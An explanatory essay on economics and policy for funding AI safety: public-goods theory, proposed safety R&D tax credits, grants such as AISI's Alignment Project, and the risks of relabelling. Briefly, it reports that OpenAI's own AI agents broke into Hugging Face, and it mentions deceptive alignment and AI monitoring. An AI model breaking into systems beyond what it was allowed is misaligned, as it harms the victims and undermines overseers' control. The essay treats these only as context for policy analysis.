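# Subsidizing Private AI Safety Work or Building Public AI Safety Institutions

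## What AI safety work produces and why markets supply too little of it

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do most of the safety research on the largest models. Charitable foundations fund a growing amount of work outside these companies, and a few governments have also funded safety work since 2023.

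Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on AI safety. It can pay other people to do the work, through tax credits, grants, prizes or promises to buy. Or it can hire its own staff, as the UK did in 2023 when it founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department. The US has a testing centre in its Commerce Department, now called CAISI. The better option depends a good deal on what the government wants for its money, because "AI safety" covers several products with very different markets.

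### Four products

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily exclude people who do not pay. Many goods have only one of these properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of academic journals, which are called club goods because one more reader takes nothing from the others, but the publisher can lock out anyone who has not paid. The paper, by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and about a dozen other institutions, is the fullest attempt so far to apply these categories to AI safety.

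Published research comes closest to being a pure public good. If someone publishes an explanation of why a model behaves well in tests but badly outside them, every developer can use it. Patents and secrecy can hold a finding back for a while, but as Blomquist and colleagues point out, open preprints and open-source code have been the norm in the field. The computing power and specialists needed for the research, however, are private goods, and scarce. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the foundation Schmidt Sciences justifies its grants by arguing that companies have weaker commercial reasons to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off.

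A second product of AI safety work is trustworthy information about a given model. It comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Any number of people can use the results, but the developer controls access to the model and can keep the results to itself, so they become public only if somebody arranges for that. A developer also can't make the results credible on its own, because it has a stake in them. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would bring in third-party evaluators (private or nonprofit organisations that test models they did not build) and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A company that volunteers for this presumably benefits from being believed, but it has the least reason to pay for unflattering results, which are the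 most valuable to the public.

AI safety work also produces shared tools and standards, such as open-source testing software, agreed definitions of a dangerous capability, and protocols for reporting incidents. These are mostly public goods too, but somebody has to maintain them, and standards become more valuable as more people adopt them. Schmidt Sciences complains that many current tests are brittle or easy to "train to". A developer that trains its model on a published test gets a better score but makes the test less informative for everybody else, so open tests can be used up in a way that research findings can't. Keeping some tests secret avoids this problem but makes them less public.

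The benefits of safeguards inside one company's product are largely private. When a developer adds monitoring, access controls or filters to its own model, its customers get a safer product and it lowers its own risk of lawsuits and lost business, but a competitor's model stays as dangerous as before. Developers do pay for these safeguards. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security in August 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model in preparation showed early signs of reaching the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. The company also paused some frontier training, and the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

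A safeguard also protects outsiders who never bought the product, such as the company that was the victim of that break-in. A developer that does not have to compensate them will install too few safeguards. Pollution raises the same problem, and a government can deal with it here by making the developer liable or by requiring the safeguard. Paying for the safeguard out of taxes would move the cost from the company to the people it endangers. The case for public money is therefore strong for research, shared tools and independent information, but much weaker for safeguards.

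### The Samuelson condition

Somebody buying a private good compares the price with the benefit to themselves. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so the sensible comparison is between its cost and the benefit to everyone together. Paul Samuelson set this out in 1954, in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". A society has the right amount of a public good when the sum of everyone's marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to each person) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs to make):

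$$MB_1 + MB_2 + \dots + MB_n = MC$$

A company deciding alone counts only its own marginal benefit in the sum, so it stops paying for safety work where $MB_i = MC$, which is usually much too early.

Suppose a piece of research shared by three developers costs $1. It returns $0.40 to each developer, perhaps because each can skip some work of its own, and $2.00 to the public in lower risk, for a total benefit of 3 × $0.40 + $2.00 = $3.20. By Samuelson's condition, the research is well worth doing, and more of it is worth doing until the total return on another dollar falls to $1. Yet no developer pays for it, because each would spend $1 to get $0.40 back.

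If all three developers put in a dollar, each gets back $1.20 (40 cents on each of three dollars) and comes out 20 cents ahead. But if one stays out while the other two pay, it collects 80 cents without spending anything, and the other two each lose 20 cents. Whatever the others do, each developer does better by staying out and free riding on any contributions they make. A binding agreement among the three would solve this problem but would still ignore the public's $2. The developers would keep paying only until their combined return on another dollar fell to a dollar, and the public would want them to continue well past that point.

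The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the $2. Its size depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research (work on making models more able). Extra safety research therefore means worse service for customers or later progress. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research lowers that probability to 51% in Gan's baseline simulation. If it is 25% at full speed, the same policy lowers it to 14%. These figures follow from assumed parameters and are not estimates of the real risk. But they show that two officials with different guesses about the danger could credit the same policy with very different reductions in risk, in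 this case 24 and 11 percentage points.

### Safety work that also improves the model

Some safety work returns more than 40 cents on the dollar to the developer. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also sells better, so the developer might earn $1.10 for each dollar spent on that research and would do it without outside help. Markets supply this kind of safety work reasonably well, but they undersupply work that earns the developer little.

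A government that wants to pay only for the safety work that markets undersupply has to distinguish it from the rest. Blomquist and colleagues call this difficulty the "safety-capability paradox": many safety measures need advanced capabilities to work, and many safety findings make models more capable. They list some work that seems separable from capability, including monitoring for harmful content, incident response and shutdown mechanisms. They list other work as tightly bound up with it, including technical alignment research (roughly, getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and improvements in reliability. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is cited both as research that could make riskier applications possible and as work that governments can credibly separate from capability. These inconsistencies reflect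 how hard the line is to draw. That difficulty also leaves room for what they call safety-washing, which is describing capability work in the language of safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same problem when trying to define capability work. They wanted a definition that would let a law or a voluntary agreement limit the computing power companies use for such work, and that would still hold up if companies tried to relabel what they do. They concluded that no definition could accurately pick out the activities that end up improving capabilities, so they chose to risk counting harmless work as capability work rather than miss capability work. A subsidy office that followed the same rule would turn away some genuine safety research, while one that followed the opposite rule would pay for a lot of product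 development, probably including projects that companies had already budgeted for.

### Free riding between countries

The same problem arises if the three developers in the example are countries. Safety research that one government pays for is available to the others, and a disaster that one government prevents might have harmed them all, so each has a reason to let another go first. Blomquist and colleagues add that a government may also hold back because it fears that while it spends on safety, its rivals will spend on military AI or economic advantage. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that several people in the industry said competition between labs and between countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

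How bad free riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine. For "best-shot" goods, such as defence against asteroids, only the best single effort counts, so one willing country is enough. For other goods, such as cutting carbon emissions, the total counts. For "weakest-link" goods, such as eradicating a disease, the weakest effort counts. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, borrowed this scheme from the economist Scott Barrett and classed the technical problem of controlling a very advanced AI as best-shot, because once anyone solves it, everyone has the solution, and a large country might find it worth paying for all the work alone. Blomquist and colleagues likewise treat fundamental technical advances as a best-shot good, but they class basic monitoring of AI development as weakest-link, since an unsafe system built anywhere could harm people everywhere.

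If that sorting is right, free riding between countries is a weaker excuse for not funding research than it first appears. The US, China, or perhaps a mid-sized country with good universities could come out ahead even if it paid for a technical breakthrough alone. However, AI Impacts was considering a world in which governments lead AI development, and it expected a serious attempt at the technical problem only if there was no race. Today governments do not lead, and there is a race. And if developers are not required to use a solution, it protects people only from those who choose to use it, so safety still depends on the weakest link.

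Blomquist and colleagues raise several doubts about calling AI safety a public good. When everyone shares a responsibility, it can happen that no one acts on it, so the label may take pressure off the few companies and states that could actually make AI safer. Companies may also invest less if others expect them to bear the costs and then give the results away. The paper also reports a criticism from the debate over Covid vaccines, that talk of public goods treats the state only as a fixer of markets and never as a provider in its own right. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development. And states may keep safety tools secret when the tools seem to give them an advantage, in which case the tools are not public goods in practice.

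The worry about responsibility is the most serious one for a government offering subsidies. Because safety benefits everyone, the public should pay for published research, but not for most of what a company does to keep its own product from hurting people. It is easy to miss this distinction and conclude that the public should pay for all safety work.

### Paying for the work and doing it

A government can pay others through push or pull funding. It pays push funding before the work is finished, as with a grant or a tax credit on research spending. It pays pull funding only for a result, as with a prize or an advance market commitment (a binding promise to buy or subsidize a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a stated standard). Taxpayers bear the risk that push-funded work comes to nothing, while pull funding leaves that risk with the researchers, who also need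 other money until they produce the result.

Pull funding requires someone to specify the result in advance and recognise it when they see it. That is easier for a tool than for open-ended research, where nobody knows what a useful finding will look like. When the government wants information about a model, it wants the truth whatever the answer, so it has to pay for the testing rather than for a particular result. It may also want to run the tests itself, because a tester that depends on developers' fees has an incentive to be lenient. But it would then have to compete with developers for qualified staff.

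Whether any of these payments is worth making depends partly on its additionality, meaning the safety work that would not have happened without it. The shared research described earlier costs a dollar and returns 40 cents to each developer. If the government covers 65 cents, a developer pays 35, gets 40 back, and goes ahead. The public gets its $2 for an outlay of 65 cents. If the government instead puts the same 65 cents toward the project that already returned $1.10 to its developer, it buys no additional safety work, because the project would have gone ahead anyway. The two payments look identical on paper, and the developer has every reason to promote the second project as enthusiastically as the first.

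Crowding out is the fall in private spending that follows when public money pays for the same thing. If a government gives a research group $10 million and a foundation responds by withdrawing $4 million, the group gains only $6 million. The effect on the whole field depends on how the $4 million is then spent. A foundation devoted to AI safety will probably spend it on other safety work, whereas a company that saves $4 million on safety research may well spend it on making its models more capable.

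Additionality is hard to observe because nobody sees what would have happened without the funding, and claims about it tend to come from the funder. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder in the field. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety groups such as the nonprofit lab Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He may be right about both, but he is describing his own foundation's grants and the public bodies that are the main alternative to them.

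### Spending in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no reliable total for AI safety spending. Philanthropic spending is the best documented part. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

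For the field as a whole, the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of foundations and funds, add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. That is a large increase from 2020. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that between $10 million and $50 million went to all work on reducing AI risk that year.

These sums are less certain than they look. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient in 2025, while the foundation's own figure is $351 million, because the bulletin counts a different set of grants. Some money appears twice, once when a large fund gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. The $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is double its figure for half a year. The $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit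 that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess at one part of a bigger pledge. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a pledge of at least $1 billion within a year for life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes, and the safety of AI models is only one of several parts of resilience as the OpenAI Foundation defines it. Funders also commit money before it is spent. For example, Coefficient's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three years.

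Much of this money depends on how well the AI companies do. The Next Web points out that if their shares fall, the budget for checking on AI shrinks just as the case for checking grows stronger.

Developers publish far less. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That figure covers one week at one company, and computing power is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model does, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Safety's share of staff or money could be well above 6%.

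*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 6% can't be applied to that bill to get a dollar figure, because it is a share of research computing only and the bill is not limited to research. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring is a different measure, which covers a safeguard on the company's own systems and leaves out whatever OpenAI spends on research that others could use. Everything that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026 comes to less than a fifth of Anthropic's bill for that one quarter.

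Even a rough total of government spending on AI safety seems to be unavailable. AISI and CAISSI have public budgets, but governments probably also fund AI safety through general science grants, defence research and tax relief for corporate research, where it isn't recorded separately from other AI work. Without separate figures, nobody can tell from the totals whether public spending has added to private spending or replaced it.

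## Tax credits for safety research at AI companies

Tax relief for corporate research may well be the largest of those unrecorded payments. The US has had a research tax credit since 1981, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) cites an official estimate that it will cost the government $189 billion in revenue from 2025 to 2029. AI companies can claim the credit, and it pays the same whether the research makes a model safer or more capable. Advocates of a special credit for safety research want to make safety work cheaper relative to a developer's other spending options.

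A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes dollar for dollar, while a deduction reduces only its taxable income. At the US corporate rate of 21%, a $100 credit saves the company $100 and a $100 deduction saves it $21. A research credit is push funding, meaning the company gets it whether or not the research succeeds. The company chooses the projects, not an official, which avoids a lot of administrative work, but it will choose the projects that benefit it most.

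### The existing US credit

Congress wanted to pay only for research that companies would not have done anyway, so the credit applies only to spending above a base. In the regular version, the base depends on a company's past research and sales, and the company gets 20% of its spending above it. But the base can't be less than half of the current year's spending, and that minimum applies to nearly all claimants. They get 20% of half their spending, or 10% of the whole.

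A simplified version of the credit pays 14% of spending above half of the company's average over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now, but it also raises that average by 33 cents in each of the next three years, cutting the credit by 2.3 cents each year. The company keeps about 7 cents, or about 8 after discounting the later losses. The Congressional Research Service puts the average effective rate across both versions at 8.2%, and concludes that the credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

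To qualify, a safety research project must involve experimentation and aim at a new or improved product, process or piece of software. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably should qualify easily. If a company studies how models in general might deceive their testers and publishes the results for everyone, it will have a harder time showing which product the research improves. The rules also exclude quality-control studies and research done after commercial production begins, so routine testing of a model already on sale may not qualify. A company can count its own researchers' wages in full, but usually only 65% of what it pays an outside contractor. These rules favour safety work that helps the company's own product, although that work needs a subsidy least.

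Computing power is a bigger complication for AI companies. The credit excludes equipment that a company buys, such as its own chips. It covers rented computer time, unless the company is the machine's "primary user". OpenAI asked the Treasury to change this rule in June 2026, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a column by the law professor Andrew Leahey, supports the change. Leahey argues that the rule was meant to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves, whereas AI companies now reserve whole blocks of a provider's data centre for security and performance. If the Treasury agrees, more of OpenAI's computing will qualify, for capability research as much as for safety. AI-written code is another complication, since Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (2026)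 found no clear guidance on how it fits the credit's tests.

### Companies without taxable profit

The US credit is not refundable, so the government does not pay out the difference if a company's credit is larger than its tax bill. In most cases, the credit can offset at most about 75% of the bill. The company can carry unused credit back one year or forward up to 20. Young companies with no more than $5 million in receipts can instead apply up to $500,000 of the credit a year against their payroll taxes, but this does not help a frontier developer.

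OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Anthropic lost $42 billion that year, although *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) notes that $34 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Accounting losses are not the same as tax losses, but companies in this position are unlikely to owe much corporate income tax.

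OpenAI and Anthropic could use a non-refundable credit only against tax on future profits. A $25 million credit earned today but not used for ten years is worth about $9.6 million at a discount rate of 10%, and nothing if the profits never come. Google's parent company, which is very profitable, could use the same credit immediately. A non-refundable safety credit would therefore help Google DeepMind much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of which company does the best safety research. A refundable credit would treat them alike, but it would amount to a cash grant that any company could claim simply by filing a tax return.

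### The 25% credit

In March 2025, the technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a separate credit for safety research. Its paper, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, begins with the story of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work on the safety of very advanced AI and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

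The group's remedy is a credit of 25% on research in eight areas:

- governance, meaning oversight and risk management
- security against attacks and unauthorised access
- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- collaboration between humans and AI

To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where security requires them, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

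The group's explainer, by Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, works through the case of an invented developer, Matrix, with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel applies the 25% to all $40 million and gets $10 million. If $S_t$ is a company's qualifying spending in year $t$, the credit $C_t$ is therefore

$$C_t = \begin{cases} 0.25\,S_t & \text{if } S_t > S_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

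Haykel then describes the $10 million as income on which Matrix pays no tax. That would make it a deduction, worth $2.1 million at the 21% rate, or about 5% of the research spending instead of 25%. The rest of the proposal makes sense only if Matrix gets the full $10 million off its tax bill. A footnote suggests that developers operating at a loss could receive a refundable credit, or one they can sell to another company.

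The rule about the previous year's spending is there to make sure that the government pays for new work, but it only decides who can claim. Once a company qualifies, it collects 25% of everything. The alternative is to pay 25% of the increase alone. Here is how the two versions would treat a company that raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million, holds it there for a year, and then adds another $1 million:

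| Year | Safety spending | Credit on all spending, if it rose | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| 2 | $120m | $30m | $5m |
| 3 | $120m | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $121m | $30.25m | $0.25m |

In year 2 the government pays $30 million for at most $20 million of extra safety work, and for less than that if the company was going to expand anyway. Under the second version it pays $5 million for the same work. The first version looks even worse in year 4, when a company that spends one more million dollars gets over $30 million for it. Companies would also be tempted to alternate between high and low spending years, or to move a few invoices across New Year.

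Paying only for the increase has a different flaw, which is that each extra dollar a company spends this year raises its baseline for next year. If the company plans to keep growing, it gains 25 cents now and loses 25 cents a year later, so its only benefit is the use of the money for a year. The original 1981 credit had a milder form of this problem because its base was the average of the previous three years. Congress changed the formula in 1989 in response to complaints.

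Neither version would get companies to do the research that most needs public money. With a 25% credit, the shared project that returns a developer 40 cents on the dollar still costs it 75 cents, so it doesn't go ahead. A credit at rate $c$ changes a company's decision only on projects that return between $1 - c$ dollars and one dollar per dollar spent. At 25%, those projects return between 75 cents and a dollar, so they nearly pay for themselves already and probably look a lot like product development. The 40-cent project would need a credit of more than 60%, and the government would then pay that share of the cost of every profitable project too.

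The Congressional Research Service calculates that a general research credit of 14% to 21% would compensate companies for the benefits their research brings to others, if those benefits make the total return two to four times the companies' own return. The calculation covers research on which companies at least recover their costs, so it does not support a figure like 25% for the 40-cent project, which never recovers its costs.

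The duty to publish is the best part of the proposal because it lets everyone use private research. But it also reduces the range of projects that the credit can make worthwhile for a company. If a project would return 80 cents per dollar spent when the company keeps the results to itself, but only 70 cents when competitors can read them, a 25% credit would make the project worthwhile only if the results stayed private.

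### *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, proposed using the tax system more broadly. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* lists four parts of their 2025 draft: a credit for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for companies that fail to comply, and public safety research funded by those penalties. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel published the article in 2026 under a new title, *Racing to Safety*. It describes three mechanisms, with the penalties merged into a plan to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend them on public safety work. They claim that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe.

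Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the research credit would cover spending on work such as alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks, and training staff in secure design. Companies might also be allowed to deduct safety costs faster than other costs.

Tax credits can also go to AI companies' customers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a 10% credit on a business's use of a certified model. This would reach developers that make no profit, because only their customers need to owe tax, and foreign developers that sell in the US. Arbel's precedent is tax relief for energy-efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in other countries to redesign their products. An appliance's electricity use is easy to measure, but Arbel wants certification to cover properties such as "resistance to deceptive alignment", where deceptive alignment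 means that a model only appears to share its makers' aims. No dependable test for this exists, and Arbel concedes that a full set of criteria may not be available yet.

The credit could also be very expensive. If all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had qualified, a 10% credit would have cost $1.7 billion, nearly as much as philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in the whole year. The true cost would be lower, because many customers are abroad or owe no tax. Still, most of the money would go to people who would have bought the product anyway.

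The research credit has a closer precedent in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of such drugs. Arbel stresses that drug companies were not short of money in 1983, and that the credit worked by changing how they spent additional money. On this view, OpenAI's wealth is not an argument against a safety credit. The company had plenty of computing power, but by Arbel's account it gave its Superalignment team 1% or 2% of it instead of the promised 20%.

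### How companies respond to research credits

Economists measure the response to a credit as an elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1%. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier studies estimated it at about 1, and more recent ones at 2 to 4. Based on the more recent estimates, the existing US credit raises research spending by 17% to 34%.

The value of a credit depends heavily on which elasticity applies to AI safety research. In the example above, a 25% credit raised spending by 20%, which implies an elasticity of 0.8. With an elasticity of 2, the same company would raise its spending from $100 million to $150 million, and the government would pay $37.5 million for $50 million of extra work. That is a decent bargain, even though the credit applies to all spending. The government breaks even if spending rises by a third, to about $133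 million, because each dollar of credit then brings one dollar of extra research. Nobody seems to have estimated the elasticity for AI safety research. Even with an elasticity of 4, a 25% credit would only have doubled the Superalignment team's share of computing power, to between 2% and 4%.

One of the best studies behind the higher estimates, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and four co-authors, uses a 2008 change in UK tax relief for research. The government raised the asset limit for a more generous rate of relief from €43 million to €86 million. The study compared companies that had been just below the new limit in 2007 with companies just above it, which should have been alike in most other ways. Those just below it roughly doubled their research spending and filed about 60% more patents, so they were not merely relabelling their costs. A 2016 version of the paper estimated an elasticity of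 about 2.6.

The study's explanation for such a large effect is that these smaller companies were short of cash. Unlike the US credit, the UK relief also paid cash to loss-making companies. Frontier developers can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, so there is less reason to expect a discount to double their safety research.

Wesley Yin studied the orphan drug credit in a 2008 paper, *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. The credit covered 50% of clinical trial costs, twice the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. (Congress cut it to 25% in 2017.) Yin counted new clinical trials for rare diseases before and after the Orphan Drug Act and compared them with trials for other diseases. For the more common rare diseases, new trials per year rose by about 69% and stayed up. For the rarest ones, the effect was small and did not last.

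As the arithmetic of the 40-cent project suggests, the credit helped when the market for a drug was almost large enough to justify developing it, but did little when there was hardly any market. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for an approved orphan drug, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the credit. A company gets no exclusive sales from safety research it has to publish.

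### Relabelling

The most worrying study for a designer of safety credits is *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), by Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu. It examines a programme that cut a company's profit tax from 25% to 15% if its research spending passed a set share of sales. The threshold was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones. A suspicious number of companies reported spending just above their threshold. Their administrative costs dropped at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled ordinary expenses as research. The paper estimates that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

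The Americans for Responsible Innovation credit has the same kind of threshold, with a large reward for going slightly over it. In simulations by Chen and co-authors, however, a threshold stimulates real research more effectively than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common.

Chinese tax inspectors had to distinguish research from administration, while American inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from product research, even though the same engineers may do both on the same chips in the same week. Some of the eight areas are defined with little attempt to separate the two. One example is research on how people and AI work well together, which any company would do to make its product pleasant to use.

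In Narotzki's account, Eyal and Arbel reply that waiting for perfect measures would only favour capability research, so the government should start with broad categories of spending that it can verify and refine them later. They also admit that the IRS may lack the expertise and would need retraining or outside help. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025) points out that the IRS already judges research claims, and suggests that it require detailed safety documentation and use the industry's emerging benchmarks. But Arbel acknowledges in the later article that scores on many safety tests rise when a model simply becomes more capable. Haykel says the published findings would let outsiders check what the public had paid for. That would help catch invented research, but a real paper about making a product more reliable would still qualify.

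Arbel's boldest reply is that cheating would be irrational, because labs already have every incentive to invest in capabilities and little reason to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This seems to address the wrong kind of cheating. A company could cheat without diverting any money, by doing the work it had already planned and describing some of it as safety work on a tax form that the public never sees. If a developer spends $10 billion on research and relabels 1% of it, a 25% credit brings in $25 million.

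Relabelling can make AI less safe as well as waste money. If a company can claim the credit for nearly any research, the credit is in effect a general subsidy, which may be harmful even when it goes to a fairly careful company. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) used an economic model written with two co-authors and found that subsidizing a developer often helped if it cared much more about safety than its rivals, but was often harmful if it cared only somewhat more.

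A blog post on the same kind of model, by quevivasbien, in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, sets out the reasoning. Each company $i$ buys safety $s_i$ and performance $p_i$, and its payoff is

$$S\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j} - (1 - S)\,d_i - r_i\,(X_s + X_p), \qquad S = \prod_j \frac{s_j}{1 + s_j}$$

Here $S$ is the probability that no company causes a disaster, $d_i$ is the loss company $i$ would suffer in a disaster, and $r_i$ is the price it pays for resources, of which it puts $X_s$ into safety and $X_p$ into performance. A more careful company has a higher $d_i$. If the careful company gets cheaper resources, its rival cuts corners to stay competitive. In most of the cases in the post, the world was safer when the careful company paid more for resources than its rival.

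The result assumes that any company can cause a disaster, even one that is behind. The author suspects the result could change if only the leader could cause one. The model also lowers the price of safety and performance together, so the result is not evidence against a credit that actually pays only for safety.

Payments to outsiders are harder to relabel as safety research, because there is a contract and an invoice, and the recipient keeps its own records. A credit for research that a company commissions from a university or a nonprofit could also have a higher rate, since it would not apply to the much larger sums that companies spend in-house. The Congressional Research Service mentions a similar proposal for research in general, on the grounds that collaborative work tends to be more basic. The current credit instead favors in-house research, because it generally counts only 65% of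 what a company pays outsiders for research.

### Legislation by late 2026

No AI safety tax credit seems to have become law anywhere by late 2026, and there is no sign of a bill for one in Congress. Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation was lobbying Republicans to include its proposed credit in that year's budget bill, expecting them to accept a tax break more readily than regulation. The bill passed without the credit. That September, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the US or UK would enact a tax incentive for independent security audits of AI models before 2029, and noted that no such legislation had got beyond the proposal stage.

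The budget law restored the right to deduct all domestic research costs immediately. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this deduction and the existing credit together give new research investment an effective tax rate of about minus 30%, meaning the tax code subsidizes it.

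## Research grants to companies, universities and nonprofits

A tax credit subsidizes whatever research a company chooses to do, whereas a grant funds a project the funder picks. A grant can also cover the full cost, so it can make a project worthwhile for a developer who would get back only 40 cents per dollar spent. A 25% tax credit would be too small to do this. But before the work starts, someone has to judge whether the project is good and whether it would go ahead without the grant.

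### From the call to the final report

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, foundations and companies, and its first round followed the usual steps of a government grant. The call was for research on how to stop AI systems that attempt dangerous actions from carrying them out, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Applicants had six weeks to submit 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget.

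AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and a team and budget likely to deliver. The criteria do not include additionality (whether the research depends on the grant), although applicants had to explain why they needed the money. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund did ask for research that would not otherwise occur, but any applicant can claim this, and officials have little means of checking.

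AISI's researchers reviewed the first-stage applications, then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their plans. A separate panel assessed the finished applications because, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a researcher who has helped to write a proposal may end up arguing for it.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its milestones. It covers all eligible costs, which include salaries, computing and overheads but not lobbying or staff training. Unlike a university, a two-person nonprofit may be unable to wait a month for its money, so AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. The Challenge Fund was harder for small groups because it normally paid only after AISI had approved a final report. It was still push funding in substance, since the recipient had to do the promised work but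 presumably did not need a successful result.

Recipients typically have a monthly call with an AISI researcher and submit a report on their findings at the end of the project. They own any intellectual property but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. AISI and the other funders decide about publication case by case. This rule is surprisingly loose, because the argument for publicly funding research depends on everyone being able to use the results. A fund can sensibly withhold a finding that would help attackers, but it could still make publication the default and require a reason for each exception.

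### Developers and outsiders

The largest standard Alignment Project grant is £1 million, or about $1.3 million. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend that much on computing and infrastructure in less than 20 minutes. A frontier developer can pay for a £1 million safety project itself, so a grant is unlikely to change whether it does one.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the work that a programme funds would have happened anyway. Each pound of additional work then costs the taxpayer

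$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

pounds. If $q$ is 20%, the price is £1.25. If it is 90%, which seems quite possible for a company that already has the staff, the models and the money, the price is £10. Nobody has measured $q$ for either group, but the price climbs steeply as it approaches one, so a funder should worry much more about a few grants to rich recipients than about some waste among poor ones.

UK law also limits large grants to companies. A business that has received more than £315,000 in small public grants over three years may be ineligible for more. The Alignment Project generally offers companies venture capital instead, where an investor takes a share of the business in return for funding.

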